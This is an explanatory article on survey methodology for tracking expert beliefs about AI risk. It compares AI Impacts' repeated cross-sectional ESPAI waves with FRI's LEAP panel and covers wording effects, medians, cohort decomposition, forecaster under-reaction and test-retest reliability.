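# Longitudinal Expert Panels and Repeated Cross-Sectional Surveys for Tracking Beliefs about AI Risk

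## What are the two ways of tracking expert beliefs about AI risk?

Expert beliefs about AI risk are the probabilities that people who know the field assign to serious harm from artificial intelligence, and the dates by which they expect machines to be capable of causing it. Most of these estimates concern events that have never happened, so nobody can check them against past cases. Governments and companies still have to plan, and the judgement of the people who build the technology is one of the few inputs they have. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) surveyed 2,778 AI researchers but warned against treating the predictions as a reliable guide to the truth.

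A single survey measures how worried experts are at one time. Finding out whether they are becoming more worried takes at least two surveys. For the second, researchers can go back to the same people (a longitudinal panel) or draw a new sample of similar people (a repeated cross-sectional survey), and the two methods measure different things.

### The two designs in a small town

Suppose a town is building a tram line, and every April the council asks 500 residents whether they expect it to open on time, yes or no. Survey researchers call each round of the survey, carried out over a fixed period, a *wave*. The council picks the 500 at random from the register of residents. This register is the survey's *sampling frame*, the list from which the council draws the people it invites. Anyone missing from the register has no chance of being invited.

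A council that surveys 500 people every April is running a *repeated cross-section* if it draws new names from an up-to-date register each year, and a *panel* if it goes back to the people it asked the first time.

Suppose 200 of the 500 people surveyed answer yes in the first year, and 200 of 500 answer yes in the second. *Net change*, the movement of the group's average or median between waves, is zero under either design. A panel also lets the council compare each person's two answers. It might find that 75 people went from yes to no and another 75 went from no to yes, so 150 of the 500 changed their minds. *Gross change* counts all of this movement, including the part that cancels out. New samples can't measure it, because a steady 40% is compatible with anything from nobody in town switching to 80% of the town switching (every yes becoming a no, and an equal number of noes becoming yeses).

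Suppose a housing estate fills up between the two waves. The town had 10,000 residents, of whom 4,000 expected the tram on time, and none of the original residents change their minds. Of the 2,500 newcomers, 1,500 expect it on time, so the share for the whole town rises from 40% to 44%. A new sample will show this rise, give or take sampling error. The panel will show no change, because the council recruited it before the estate existed.

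Both results are correct, because the town's opinion changed while the original residents' opinions did not. If the council had only the new samples, it might announce that residents were warming to the project, even though no resident had changed their mind. With only the panel, it would miss the estate, and the panel's 500 members would resemble the town a little less every year.

Both designs can measure net change in expert beliefs, but a panel measures it among the original members, while repeated cross-sections measure it among whoever belongs to the expert population at each date. Measuring gross change, which includes individual shifts that cancel out in the average, requires a panel. To include experts who entered the field after the first wave, researchers need to draw a new sample.

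In the 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues, the median respondent had worked in their area of AI for five years, so at least half had started in that area around 2018 or later. A panel of researchers recruited in 2016 would have contained few of these people. This matters if newcomers think differently from more experienced researchers, but a panel without new members cannot show whether they do.

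### ESPAI, the main repeated cross-section

AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has run the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI) since 2016. Each wave surveys a new sample of people who have recently published at leading machine learning venues. Nearly all of the questions in the third wave were identical to those in the first two, according to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023).

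Two of the questions matter most here. One asks when high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) will arrive, meaning the point at which unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents are to consider whether this is feasible, whatever the pace of adoption. Each of them supplies three pairs of a year and a probability, and the analysts fit a smooth curve (a gamma distribution) through the three points, so that person *i* has a curve F_i(t) giving the probability of HLMI by year *t*. They then average the curves,

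F(t) = (1/n) × [F_1(t) + F_2(t) + … + F_n(t)],

and report the year in which F(t) reaches 50%. The headline date is therefore a property of the pooled curve, and it need not match the date of the typical respondent.

For the other question, respondents assume that HLMI will exist at some point and divide 100% among five long-run outcomes for humanity, ranging from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". People usually quote the median percentage given to the "extremely bad" outcome.

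The first wave went to authors from the 2015 NIPS (now NeurIPS) and ICML conferences. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports that 352 of the 1,634 authors contacted responded. AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) describes the second wave. The organisers took all the authors from the 2021 editions of the same two conferences, split them at random between their own survey and another team's, and wrote to the roughly 4,271 whose addresses they could find. They received 738 responses, some of them partial. In 2023 they expanded from two venues to six, which accounts for much of the jump in numbers.

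| Wave | Sampling frame | Respondents | Response rate | Year for a 50% chance of HLMI | Median for "extremely bad" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Authors at NIPS and ICML, 2015 | 352 | 21% | 2061 | 5% |
| 2022 | Authors at NeurIPS and ICML, 2021 | 738 | 17% | 2059 (later restated as 2060) | 5% |
| 2023 | Authors at NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR, AAAI, IJCAI and JMLR, 2022 | 2,778 | 15% | 2047 | 5% |
| December 2024 | Authors at the same six venues, 2023 | 1,580 | 10% | 2042 | — |

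For the last row, AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* confirms the number of respondents, and its subtitle ("uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought") confirms that the dates moved earlier. The other figures are second-hand, from Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news article on the results, which AI Impacts published only in September 2026. By that account, the organisers wrote to 19,874 addresses, got 2,052 replies, and kept 1,580 after removing people they had invited by mistake. The article also gives a median risk of 10%, but that number answers a different question, about extinction or disempowerment, so it doesn't belong in the empty cell and doesn't show that the figure doubled.

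The forecast dates moved 19 years earlier over eight years of surveying, with nearly all of the shift coming after 2022. The shift is easier to follow in calendar years than in years away, because a forecast that nobody revises still gets one year closer every year. Between 2016 and 2022, the forecast went from 45 years away to 37, and AI Impacts described the timeline as about eight years shorter. But six of those eight years had passed between the surveys, so the calendar date had moved only two years, from 2061 to 2059, or one year after Grace and colleagues cleaned the 2022 data again and got 2060.

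The median risk estimate was 5% in all three waves. Because each wave surveyed new people, the published medians show only net change and cannot show how many researchers became more or less worried.

The people covered by a sampling frame can also change while its name stays the same. Grace and colleagues checked whether expanding from two venues to six had affected opinions and found no notable effect. A slower change may be a bigger problem. Portfolio reports that the team behind the December 2024 wave thinks researchers at the leading AI companies are probably under-represented, because those companies publish less and less at the six venues. If so, each new sample still represents the researchers who publish there, but is a little less representative of the people building the most advanced systems.

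### LEAP, the main standing panel

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) has run the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) since June 2025. AI Impacts invites thousands of new people to its survey every year or so, while FRI repeatedly surveys the same group of AI experts. FRI also surveys superforecasters, people with a record of very high accuracy in forecasting tournaments. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) lists LEAP alongside the ESPAI waves among the major surveys of expert opinion. According to a Greek version of a *Bloomberg* article on Insider.gr, FRI asks for specific, quantified forecasts and later measures their accuracy, which should eventually show whether the people who changed their minds were right to. The panel's main limitation for now is that it began nearly two years after the largest shift in the ESPAI dates, so it has no forecasts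 from 2022 to compare with later ones.

### What counts as a catastrophe

The percentages in headlines about AI risk are answers to several different questions, though headlines tend to treat them as answers to one. The differences are large enough to hide a real trend.

The "extremely bad" option in ESPAI is the vaguest. It gives extinction as an example, and respondents decide what else counts. They must also answer as if HLMI will exist, even if they doubt it ever will.

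To find out what people had in mind, AI Impacts added questions in 2022 about human extinction "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", without asking respondents to assume HLMI. One version asks about future AI advances in general, another about human inability to control advanced AI, and a third, added in 2023, about AI advances within the next 100 years. In 2023 the medians were 5%, 10% and 5%, respectively. The second should not be higher than the first, because losing control of AI is only one of the ways AI advances could cause extinction. Different random subsets answered each version, so no individual contradicted themselves. AI Impacts had seen the same gap in 2022 and suggested that it came either from noise or from people's tendency to find a specific story more believable than the general claim that contains it. Noise was a plausible explanation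 in 2022, when the medians came from only 149 and 162 answers, but it became much less plausible when the gap reappeared in 2023 with 1,321 and 661 answers.

FRI defines catastrophe by the number of deaths. Insider.gr reports that in late spring 2026 FRI asked about an AI-caused catastrophe that kills at least 10% of the world's population, or more than 800 million people. This covers extinction and disasters from which humanity recovers, but not a future in which everyone stays alive and nobody has any say, which the AI Impacts wording counts. Someone who mainly fears an engineered plague could consistently give FRI a high number and AI Impacts a low one, and someone who mainly fears permanent subjection to machines could do the reverse.

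Other researchers use a far lower threshold for catastrophe. GlobeNewswire's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026), a press release on a study by MIT FutureTech and the University of Queensland, defines a catastrophic outcome as more than one million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or comparable harm. Under this definition, 272 experts judged 18 of 24 categories of risk more than 10% likely to end in catastrophe if current trends continue. Five categories stayed above 10% even with reasonable, cost-effective countermeasures. The death threshold is about 800 times smaller than FRI's, and $100 billion of losses would qualify without any deaths, so these similar-looking percentages are not directly comparable to the ones above.

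### Why a trend needs one fixed wording

Each answer can be treated as the respondent's belief plus the effect of the question's wording. If the wording stays the same between two waves, its effect cancels when one wave is subtracted from the other, leaving the change in belief. If the wording changes, the difference combines the change in belief with the change in the wording's effect, and the two can't be separated using the data.

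A 2019 survey shows how rewording questions can make a trend hard to interpret. For *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues surveyed a population similar to that of the first ESPAI wave, and also resurveyed people who had answered in 2016. They reworded many of the questions, including the definition of HLMI. Their median probability of an extremely bad outcome was 2%, compared with 5% in the ESPAI waves before and after. The dip may well be due to the new wording, and AI Impacts regards much of the 2019 data as not directly comparable with its own.

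The wording of a question can change forecast dates more than several years of real events do. In 2023, Grace and colleagues gave half their respondents fixed years and asked for probabilities, and gave the other half fixed probabilities and asked for years. The first group's 50% date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) was 34 years away, and the second group's was 17. The researchers also asked some respondents when all *occupations* would be fully automatable, which ought to be close to the HLMI date, when machines can do all *tasks*. The forecast for occupations was 2116, compared with 2047 for HLMI. Both gaps are larger than the 13 years by which the HLMI date moved between the 2022 and 2023 surveys.

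A question with fixed wording seems to give good evidence that opinion has moved and in which direction, but the number of years depends on the question. Over that same interval, the forecast date for automating all occupations came forward by 48 years, from 2164 to 2116. By December 2024, on Portfolio's figures, it had come forward another 18 years, while the date for HLMI had come forward five. Both dates moved earlier, but by very different amounts, so the difference in wording does more than add a constant number of years to the forecast.

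Answers to the extinction questions can now also be compared like for like. On the general version, the median was 5% in 2022, 5% in 2023 and, according to Portfolio, 10% in December 2024. The mean rose only slightly, from 16.2% in 2023 to 18.3% in December 2024. This is the best available sign in the ESPAI series that concern has risen, but it falls well short of showing that experts' fear of extinction has doubled.

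Sometimes a survey question has to change because the field has changed. AI Impacts wanted to add work on bias in AI models to the examples in its question about AI safety research. In 2023 it gave some respondents the old wording and others the new, so it could estimate how much the change affected the answers. The answers did not differ significantly, so Grace and colleagues pooled all 1,329 of them and continued the series.

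## What can a shifting or steady median hide?

The median is the middle answer when answers are sorted from lowest to highest. It suits questions about catastrophe, where answers range from almost zero to almost certain, because a few very high answers have little effect on it. But because it depends only on the middle answer, it can stay the same when nearly everyone changes their estimate, and it can shift when nobody has changed their mind. The three invented surveys below show both cases. Each number is one researcher's estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe, in percent.

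### Three small surveys

Suppose five researchers answer 1%, 2%, 5%, 10% and 30%. A year later the same five, in the same order, answer 10%, 1%, 5%, 2% and 60%. Four of them have changed their answers, one of them from 30% to 60%, but the median is still 5%. The mean rises from 9.6% to 15.6%, but it could mislead in a different way, because the other changes cancel out and the entire rise comes from the person who went to 60%.

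In another survey, three researchers answer 1, 5 and 10, and later, in the same order, 7, 4 and 9. The median answer rises by 2 points, from 5 to 7, although two of the three lower their estimates. The individual changes are +6, −1 and −1, so the median change is a fall of 1 point.

Means don't have this problem. When the same people answer twice,

mean of second answers − mean of first answers = mean of (second answer − first answer).

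In the example, both sides equal 4/3. The rule doesn't hold for medians, because the person in the middle can change. Here the middle position passed from the researcher who first answered 5 to the one who jumped from 1 to 7. Panel reports should therefore give the median of the individual changes, or at least the number of people who went up and down, alongside the two medians.

The last survey draws a new sample for its second wave. The first sample answers 1, 2, 5, 10 and 30, the new one answers 2, 5, 10, 20 and 30, and the median doubles from 5 to 10. Suppose these five people are the whole field. The researcher who said 1% has retired, a newcomer who thinks the risk is 20% has arrived, and the other four have given the same answers as before. The field has become more worried, but nobody in it has changed their mind. (If the field is large, the luck of the draw could produce the same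 result.)

The ESPAI median for extinction or disempowerment reportedly doubled while the mean rose only slightly. This may have happened because people answer in round numbers, which can make a median jump. If 49 of 100 respondents say 10% or more and the other 51 say 5%, the median is 5%. If two of those 51 said 10% instead, the median would be 10%.

### Changed minds and changed membership

Sociologists have the same problem with public attitudes, which can change because people change their minds or because older generations die and younger ones replace them. They solve it by following cohorts, groups of people who were born or joined a profession at about the same time. Each wave of a repeated cross-section draws people from the same cohorts, so analysts can track a cohort's average over time.

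Firebaugh's decomposition, named after the sociologist Glenn Firebaugh, splits a trend into change within cohorts and replacement of cohorts. In its regression form, analysts pool all the waves and fit

answer = b₀ + b₁ × (survey year) + b₂ × (cohort year) + error.

For AI researchers, the natural cohort year is the year they entered the field. The coefficient b₁ is then the yearly change in the answers of people who entered at the same time, and b₂ is the difference between people who entered one year apart and answered in the same wave. The two parts of the trend are

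- change within cohorts = b₁ × (last survey year − first survey year)
- cohort replacement = b₂ × (average cohort year in the last wave − average cohort year in the first wave).

In real data, the two parts add up only roughly to the total change, because cohorts rarely differ by a constant amount. They add up exactly in the invented example below. The "answer" columns give each cohort's mean probability of catastrophe.

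| Entered the field | Share of field, 2019 | Answer, 2019 | Share of field, 2023 | Answer, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 50% | 6% | 25% | 8% |
| 2016 | 50% | 10% | 25% | 12% |
| 2020 | — | — | 50% | 16% |
| Whole field | 100% | 8% | 100% | 13% |

The field's mean rises by five points. Both older cohorts rose by two points in four years, so b₁ is 0.5. Change within cohorts therefore accounts for 0.5 × 4 = 2 points. Each cohort is four points above the one that entered four years earlier, so b₂ is 1. The average year of entry moved from 2014 to 2017, so replacement accounts for 1 × 3 = 3 points. A panel recruited in 2019 that kept all its members would have shown a rise from 8% to 10%, without the three points that came from replacement.

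There is also a version that needs no regression. Keskintürk (2026), in *Visualizing the Dynamics of Opinion Change*, sets out a related method that divides the change exactly into three terms. Write s₁ and s₂ for a cohort's share of the population in the two waves, and y₁ and y₂ for its average answer. For the cohorts present in both waves,

within-cohort change W = sum of s₁ × (y₂ − y₁)

interaction R = sum of (s₂ − s₁) × (y₂ − y₁).

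The composition term C is the sum of (s₂ − s₁) × y₁ over those same cohorts, plus s₂ × y₂ for each cohort that has entered the field, minus s₁ × y₁ for each cohort that has left. In the invented field, W is 2, C is 4 and R is −1, which again sum to 5. The interaction term R is negative because the two older cohorts became more worried while their share of the field halved. The regression has no separate term for this interaction, so the remaining three points (C + R) are all counted as replacement.

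Keskintürk applied the method to American support for laws against interracial marriage, using the General Social Survey, a long-running repeated cross-section. Between the early and late 1970s, support fell by 4.5 points. Change within cohorts accounted for 2.4 points of this and composition for 1.8. Over the next five years support fell by 4.7 points, so the two periods look alike on a chart of the overall percentage, but composition accounted for 4.5 points of the second decline and change within cohorts for only 0.5.

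In a national population, cohort replacement often explains the smaller part of a change in opinion. American tolerance of Communists and atheists rose by about 23 points between 1954 and 1972–73. In *Communism, Conformity, Cohorts, and Categories*, Davis attributed about five of those points to cohort replacement and another four to the better education of later cohorts. But a national population turns over through births and deaths, which is much slower than turnover among AI researchers. Because many ESPAI respondents are recent arrivals, replacement could plausibly explain a much larger share of any trend in their field.

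The decomposition assumes that people don't leave a cohort, or stop answering surveys, because of their opinions. This assumption can fail in surveys of published authors. Suppose the least worried of the researchers who entered in 2016 take jobs at companies that publish little. They drop out of the sampling frame, the average worry among the remaining 2016 entrants rises, and the decomposition counts the rise as a change of opinion within the cohort. Even without this problem, a cohort's average can hide individual changes of opinion, just as the average for the whole field can.

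### How to read a turnover table

A turnover table shows both answers from each matched respondent, a person who answered the same question in both waves. The rows give the earlier answer and the columns give the later one. The 100 researchers in this table are invented.

| Earlier answer | Later: below 5% | Later: 5% to below 20% | Later: 20% or more | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 5% | 28 | 9 | 3 | 40 |
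| 5% to below 20% | 8 | 20 | 7 | 35 |
| 20% or more | 4 | 6 | 15 | 25 |
| Total | 40 | 35 | 25 | 100 |

The right-hand column shows the totals for the earlier wave, and the bottom row shows those for the later wave. These totals are all that two separate samples would provide. Only a panel can fill in the cells inside the table. The diagonal from top left to bottom right holds the 63 people who stayed in the same band. The cells above it hold the 19 people who became more worried, and the cells below it hold the 18 who became less worried. So 37 people changed bands, but the totals are the same in both waves.

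Each row shows where one starting group ended up. Of the 25 people who began at 20% or more, 15 stayed there and four dropped below 5%. These figures help show whether high estimates are settled convictions. However, some of the moves will be random error rather than real changes of view, and we can't tell which from the table.

The choice of bands also affects how much movement the table shows. A researcher who goes from 5% to 19% stays on the diagonal, while one who goes from 4% to 5% counts as a mover. Narrower bands pick up more movement but leave only a few people in each cell, so for a small panel it may be better to list the individual changes.

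If the totals differ between waves, the difference sets a minimum for gross change. If the top band had grown from 25 people to 35, at least ten of the 100 would have moved into it.

### Average and individual forecasts in economics

The *Survey of Professional Forecasters*, which collects quarterly forecasts for the US economy, has let economists study this gap between averages and individuals for decades. It began in 1968, and the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia took it over in 1990. Participants predict figures such as growth and unemployment for the current quarter and each of the next four (Croushore and Stark, 2019, *Fifty Years of the Survey of Professional Forecasters*). The staff keep a record of each person's forecasts but publish them without names, so that participants aren't tempted to seek publicity with an extreme prediction.

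About 40 forecasters take part each quarter, and half of them contribute for 16 quarters or more. The survey is a panel whose membership changes over time, and researchers can calculate both the average forecast and each person's revisions. They can also check the forecasts, because the official figures arrive within about a year.

Coibion and Gorodnichenko (2015), in *Information Rigidity and the Expectations Formation Process*, used these data to test whether the average forecast (economists call it the *consensus*) reacts fully to news. Suppose the forecasters predict next year's inflation in one quarter and predict it again, for the same period, in the next. The difference between the two average forecasts is the revision, and the difference between actual inflation and the later forecast is the error. The test is a regression of one on the other:

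actual − latest forecast = c + β × (latest forecast − previous forecast) + noise.

If β is zero, the revision does not help predict the error. If β is positive, inflation tends to come in above the new forecast after an upward revision and below it after a downward one. This means the forecast moved in the right direction but not far enough, which is called under-reaction. If β is negative, the forecast moved too far.

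In the working-paper version, Coibion and Gorodnichenko (2010) estimated β at 1.23 for inflation between 1969 and 2010, with a standard error of 0.50. On that estimate, when the average forecast rises by half a point, actual inflation is about 0.6 points above the new forecast. The forecast has made about 45% (1 ÷ 2.23) of the move it should have made.

This account doesn't require forecasters to be irrational. If each one sees only a noisy signal about the economy, it makes sense to revise only part of the way toward it. The noise cancels out in the average, so the average reflects more information than any one forecaster has. But it still adjusts only partially, because each forecaster revises cautiously without knowing what the others know. Forecasters may instead update only occasionally, in which case the same β implies one update every six to seven months.

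If that were the whole explanation, individual forecasters' revisions would not predict their own errors. In *Overreaction in Macroeconomic Expectations*, Bordalo, Gennaioli and colleagues (2020) tested this by running the regression on individual forecasts as well as the average. They used 22 series of forecasts from the Philadelphia Fed's survey and Blue Chip, a similar survey of major financial institutions. For the average forecast, β was positive in 17 of the 22 series and significantly so, at the 5% level, in nine. For individuals, it was negative in 14 series and significantly negative in eight.

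These are some of their results from the Philadelphia Fed's survey:

| Forecast | β for the average forecast | β for individuals, pooled |
|---|---|---|
| Nominal GDP | 0.56 | −0.22 |
| Industrial production | 0.71 | −0.16 |
| State and local government spending | 0.63 | −0.43 |
| Inflation (GDP price index) | 1.41 | 0.18 |
| Unemployment | 0.82 | 0.34 |

The sign flips in the top three rows. The individual inflation figure is not significantly different from zero. For unemployment and short-term interest rates, both the average and the individuals under-react.

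A group can under-react even though each member over-reacts, if the members react to different news. Imagine two forecasters who begin with the same inflation forecast. Each quarter brings two unrelated pieces of news, each equally likely to push inflation up or down by one point. One forecaster hears only about energy prices and the other only about wages. Each should move their forecast by one point but moves it by 1.5.

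If both pieces of news point upwards, both forecasters raise their forecasts by 1.5, and their average rises by the same amount. Inflation rises by 2, so the average is 0.5 too low. If the pieces point in opposite directions, neither the average nor inflation changes. So whenever the average moves, it moves too little, and β for the average is 0.5 ÷ 1.5, or +0.33.

The energy forecaster's own record is different. When she raises her forecast by 1.5, the wage news she hasn't heard is as likely to be bad as good, so inflation rises by 2 half the time and by 0 the other half. The average rise is 1, so she overshoots by 0.5 on average. Her β and her colleague's are both −0.33.

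Bordalo and colleagues explain their results with a fuller model along these lines, and estimate that forecasters react to news about 50% more strongly than they should. Forecasters also appear to attend to different news. In an average quarter, only 2% of those forecasting nominal GDP left their forecast unchanged, yet in 77% of quarters fewer than 80% of them revised in the same direction. Much of the individual movement therefore cancels out in the average.

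If both imaginary forecasters heard both pieces of news, each would move by 3 when inflation moved by 2, and the average would overshoot too. So how an average behaves depends partly on how much of the news is shared. Consistent with this, Coibion and Gorodnichenko found that the usual sluggishness largely disappeared after the attacks of 11 September 2001, which every forecaster saw.

Economists still disagree about whether individual forecasters over-react to new information. Fuhrer examined individual answers from the Philadelphia Fed's survey and two others, and concluded that respondents significantly under-react. The negative coefficients could also arise without over-reaction. If someone's latest forecast is too high by mistake, the mistake raises the revision and lowers the error, which creates a negative β. Bordalo and colleagues tried to rule this out by comparing errors in forecasts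 for one quarter with revisions to forecasts for another, and still found over-reaction. The sign flip in their results looks fairly solid, but the claim that individual forecasters generally over-react is less secure.

The economic data show that how fast an average moves is poor evidence of how its members respond to news. The steady ESPAI median for an extremely bad outcome could mean that AI researchers ignored seven years of progress, or equally that many of them reacted strongly to different developments, some alarming and some reassuring. A panel would show which happened, but it couldn't show whether a revised estimate of extinction risk was an over-reaction, because there is no official figure to compare it with.

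## How well does each design separate real change from noise?

Two waves of a survey rarely produce the same average, even when nobody in the field has changed their mind. In a repeated cross-section, one sample will by chance contain a few more worried researchers than the other. In a panel, the same people answer each time, but they round their answers, misread a word or feel gloomier in one wave than in another. Before interpreting a trend, an analyst has to estimate how much movement these accidents would cause on their own.

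### The error in a change between two averages

The usual measure of noise is the *standard error*, the typical distance between a sample's estimate and the figure the whole field would have given. Its square, the *variance*, is easier to use in algebra.

Let n people answer in each wave, and let σ be the standard deviation of their answers (a measure of how widely they spread around the average), which for simplicity is the same in both waves. The variance of one wave's mean is then σ²/n. For the change between the two waves,

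variance of change = variance of first mean + variance of second mean − 2 × covariance of the two means.

The covariance is positive when the two means tend to err in the same direction. If the second sample consists of new people, the luck of the first draw has no bearing on the second. The covariance is zero, and the variance of the change is

2σ²/n.

A panel that happens to contain too many pessimists in the first wave will still contain them in the second. They push both means up by about the same amount, and most of the error disappears when the analyst subtracts one mean from the other. How much disappears depends on ρ (rho), the correlation between a person's two answers. The covariance of one person's two answers is ρσ², averaging over n people divides it by n, and the variance of the change becomes

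2σ²/n − 2ρσ²/n = 2σ²(1 − ρ)/n.

If only a share P of the first sample answers again, and new people fill the other places, only those Pn people contribute to the covariance. It falls to Pρσ²/n, and the variance of the change is

2σ²(1 − Pρ)/n.

Setting P to 0 or 1 gives the other two formulas. National statistical offices often replace part of their samples on more complicated schedules, and *On the Covariance Between Related Horvitz-Thompson Estimators* derives a general solution for these schedules.

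The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a change to which the formulas can be applied. In summer 2025, and again in April and May 2026, FRI asked LEAP members how large AI's impact on society would be by 2040, using a ten-level scale of technologies on which credit cards are level 7, electricity is 8 and the rise of humans is 10. Each member gave a probability for each level, and FRI used these to calculate an expected level. Among experts who answered both times, the mean expected level rose by 0.20, from 7.86 to 8.06.

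Whether 0.20 is a lot depends on the other quantities. The figures below assume σ = 1.2, ρ = 0.7 and 200 respondents each time.

| Design | Variance of the change | Standard error | A rise of 0.20, in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| New sample each time | 0.0144 | 0.12 | 1.7 |
| Half the sample re-interviewed | 0.0094 | 0.097 | 2.1 |
| Full panel | 0.0043 | 0.066 | 3.0 |

If opinion in the field had not changed, chance would still produce a gap of at least 1.7 standard errors about one time in ten, and a gap of at least 3.0 about one time in 400. The same rise is therefore weak evidence of real change in the design where it equals 1.7 standard errors, and fairly solid evidence in the design where it equals 3.0.

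The assumed values can't be far off. They imply that individual changes have a standard deviation of 0.93, so if the changes follow a bell curve, about 71% of people would stay within one level of their first answer, close to the 74% that FRI reported. The panel's advantage shrinks if people are less consistent. With ρ at 0.4, the panel's standard error is 0.093, and the rise is 2.2 standard errors.

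A repeated cross-section can match the precision of the panel of 200 by surveying more people, 200 ÷ (1 − 0.7), or about 667, in each wave. Samples the size of the last two ESPAI waves (2,778 and 1,580) would reduce the standard error to 0.038 if everyone answered the question. Expert panels are rarely that large, so re-asking the same people is often the only practical way to detect a small change. However, the formulas cover only random sampling error. If a panel's least worried members stop answering, its estimate can be biased even when its standard error is tiny.

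New samples do better when the aim is to estimate a level by averaging over waves, perhaps because the group of interest is small. The covariance is now added instead of subtracted, and the variance of the average of two waves is

σ²(1 + Pρ)/(2n).

With the same numbers, the standard error is 0.060 for new samples and 0.078 for the panel. The gap widens with more waves because panel members who are pessimistic in one wave are mostly still pessimistic in the next, so asking them again adds little information. If the correlation between any two waves is 0.7, pooling five waves of the panel gives a standard error of 0.074, compared with 0.085 for a single wave. Pooling five new samples of 200 would give 0.038.

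### Medians and skewed probabilities

These formulas are for means, but the headline figures on AI risk are mostly medians of very skewed answers. The standard error of a median depends on how many answers lie near that median. The textbook formula is no longer valid when people choose 5% or 10% and almost nothing in between.

Analysts usually use the *bootstrap* instead. They treat the sample as the whole field, randomly draw a new sample of the same size from it (so that some people appear more than once and others not at all), and recompute the change in the median. After a few thousand repetitions, the spread of the results shows how much the change could vary by chance. For a repeated cross-section, they resample each wave separately. For a panel, they have to resample people and keep each person's two answers together, because separating them would lose the correlation that makes a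 panel precise.

The median can be unstable when respondents answer in round numbers. If 51 of 100 respondents say 5% and 49 say 10%, as in the earlier example, the median will be 10% in nearly four out of ten bootstrap samples. The bootstrap interval for this median therefore runs from 5% to 10%, so a published doubling may be only sampling noise.

There is also the matter of which scale to measure change on. A move from 1% to 2% and a move from 50% to 51% are both one percentage point, but the first doubles the risk and the second hardly alters it. Many analysts convert a probability p to *log-odds*,

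ln(p ÷ (1 − p)),

where a move from 1% to 2% is as large as one from 50% to 67%. A piece of evidence of a given strength should shift everyone by the same amount on this scale, whatever they believed before, so it suits questions about how strongly people reacted to news. Percentage points are better for questions about expected harm, because going from 50% to 67% adds 17 times as many expected deaths as going from 1% to 2%.

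Log-odds are infinite at 0% and 100%, so the analyst has to replace a zero with some small number. The choice of number affects the results. Someone who drops from 1% to 0% moves 2.3 units if zero becomes 0.1%, and 4.6 units if it becomes 0.01%. If a panel has more than a few zeros, it is worth running the analysis with both values.

### Noise in one person's answers

Random errors largely cancel in an average of 200 people, but in a turnover table every error looks like a change of mind, so noise nearly always inflates gross change.

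Rounding distorts the record the same way the bands of a turnover table do. If a researcher rounds to the nearest 5%, a belief that rises from 7.4% to 7.6% appears to double, and one that rises from 8% to 12% appears not to change.

Noise also produces *regression to the mean*, the tendency of extreme first answers to be followed by less extreme ones. People at the top of the first wave include some who really are that worried and some who overstated their worry that day, and the second kind will probably give a lower answer next time. If the spread of answers stays the same, the expected second answer is

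average + ρ × (first answer − average).

With an average of 8 and ρ at 0.7, people who first answered 10 will give 9.4 on average in the second wave, and people who answered 6 will give 6.6. An analyst could easily report that the two groups were converging even if nobody had changed their mind. Revelle and Condon, in *Reliability*, list such regression artifacts among the problems with using a measure that has low reliability. Reliability is the share of the variation in answers that comes from real differences between people rather than from error.

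A third wave offers some protection. If the analyst uses first-wave answers to pick out the most worried people, then compares their second-wave answers with their third, the errors that put people in the group no longer distort the comparison.

Survey answers can be unstable. In the 1950s, the political scientist Philip Converse and his colleagues put the same policy questions to the same Americans roughly every two years. On a typical question, only about 13 people in 20 took the same side in two consecutive interviews, when random answers would have given 10 in 20. Converse concluded that large parts of the public had no real opinion on these issues. Answers to his least stable question, about the roles of government and private business in areas such as housing and electricity, best fitted a pattern in which a small core of people never changed their views and everyone else answered at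 random.

If a share s of people hold a firm opinion and the rest choose between two answers at random, then s + (1 − s)/2 of them will give the same answer twice. If 13/20 of people do so, s is only 30%.

The same figure would also appear if everyone held a firm opinion but picked the side they disagree with 23% of the time, because the question is vague or they have a different example in mind that day. A person's two answers match when both reflect their opinion or neither does, and 0.77² + 0.23² is also about 0.65. A third interview would not show which explanation is right, since under both, 47.5% of people give the same answer all three times. *Nonattitudes and American Public Opinion* used the 1956, 1958 and 1960 interviews to reject the view that only 20 to 30 per cent of Americans had true attitudes, arguing in part that an attitude can allow for some variation in the answers.

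Experts should give steadier answers than the general public. Converse guessed, from voting records, that about 18 in 20 members of Congress would take the same side of an issue twice. AI researchers are presumably about as steady on questions about language models, but they may be closer to the public on the probability of human extinction, because many have probably never estimated it before being surveyed.

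### Why separating error from change takes three waves

The correlation between a person's two answers can fall below 1 because the answers contain error or because beliefs really changed. With two waves, there is no way to apportion the blame. Write R for reliability and S for *stability*, the correlation between people's true beliefs in the two waves. The observed correlation is their product,

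r₁₂ = R × S₁₂.

The correlation r₁₂ gives one equation for two unknowns, R and the stability of beliefs. If r₁₂ is 0.6, R could be 0.6 with the order of beliefs unchanged, R could be 1 with a good deal of real change, or R could be 0.75 and stability 0.8.

The sociologist David Heise showed in 1969 that a third wave solves the problem, and Valera, in *Two Path Analytic Models of Test-Retest Reliability*, works through his method. The third wave brings one new unknown and two new equations:

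r₂₃ = R × S₂₃

r₁₃ = R × S₁₂ × S₂₃.

R appears only once in the last equation, because error enters an answer when the person gives it and doesn't build up between waves. Real change does build up, which is why both stabilities are there. Multiplying the first two correlations and dividing by the third leaves

R = r₁₂ × r₂₃ ÷ r₁₃.

Take correlations of 0.6 between neighbouring waves and 0.5 between the first and the third. If every inconsistency were real change, the last figure would be 0.6 × 0.6, or 0.36. If every inconsistency were error, it would be 0.6, because the passage of time would make no difference. The observed 0.5 lies in between, and the formula gives

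0.6 × 0.6 ÷ 0.5 = 0.72.

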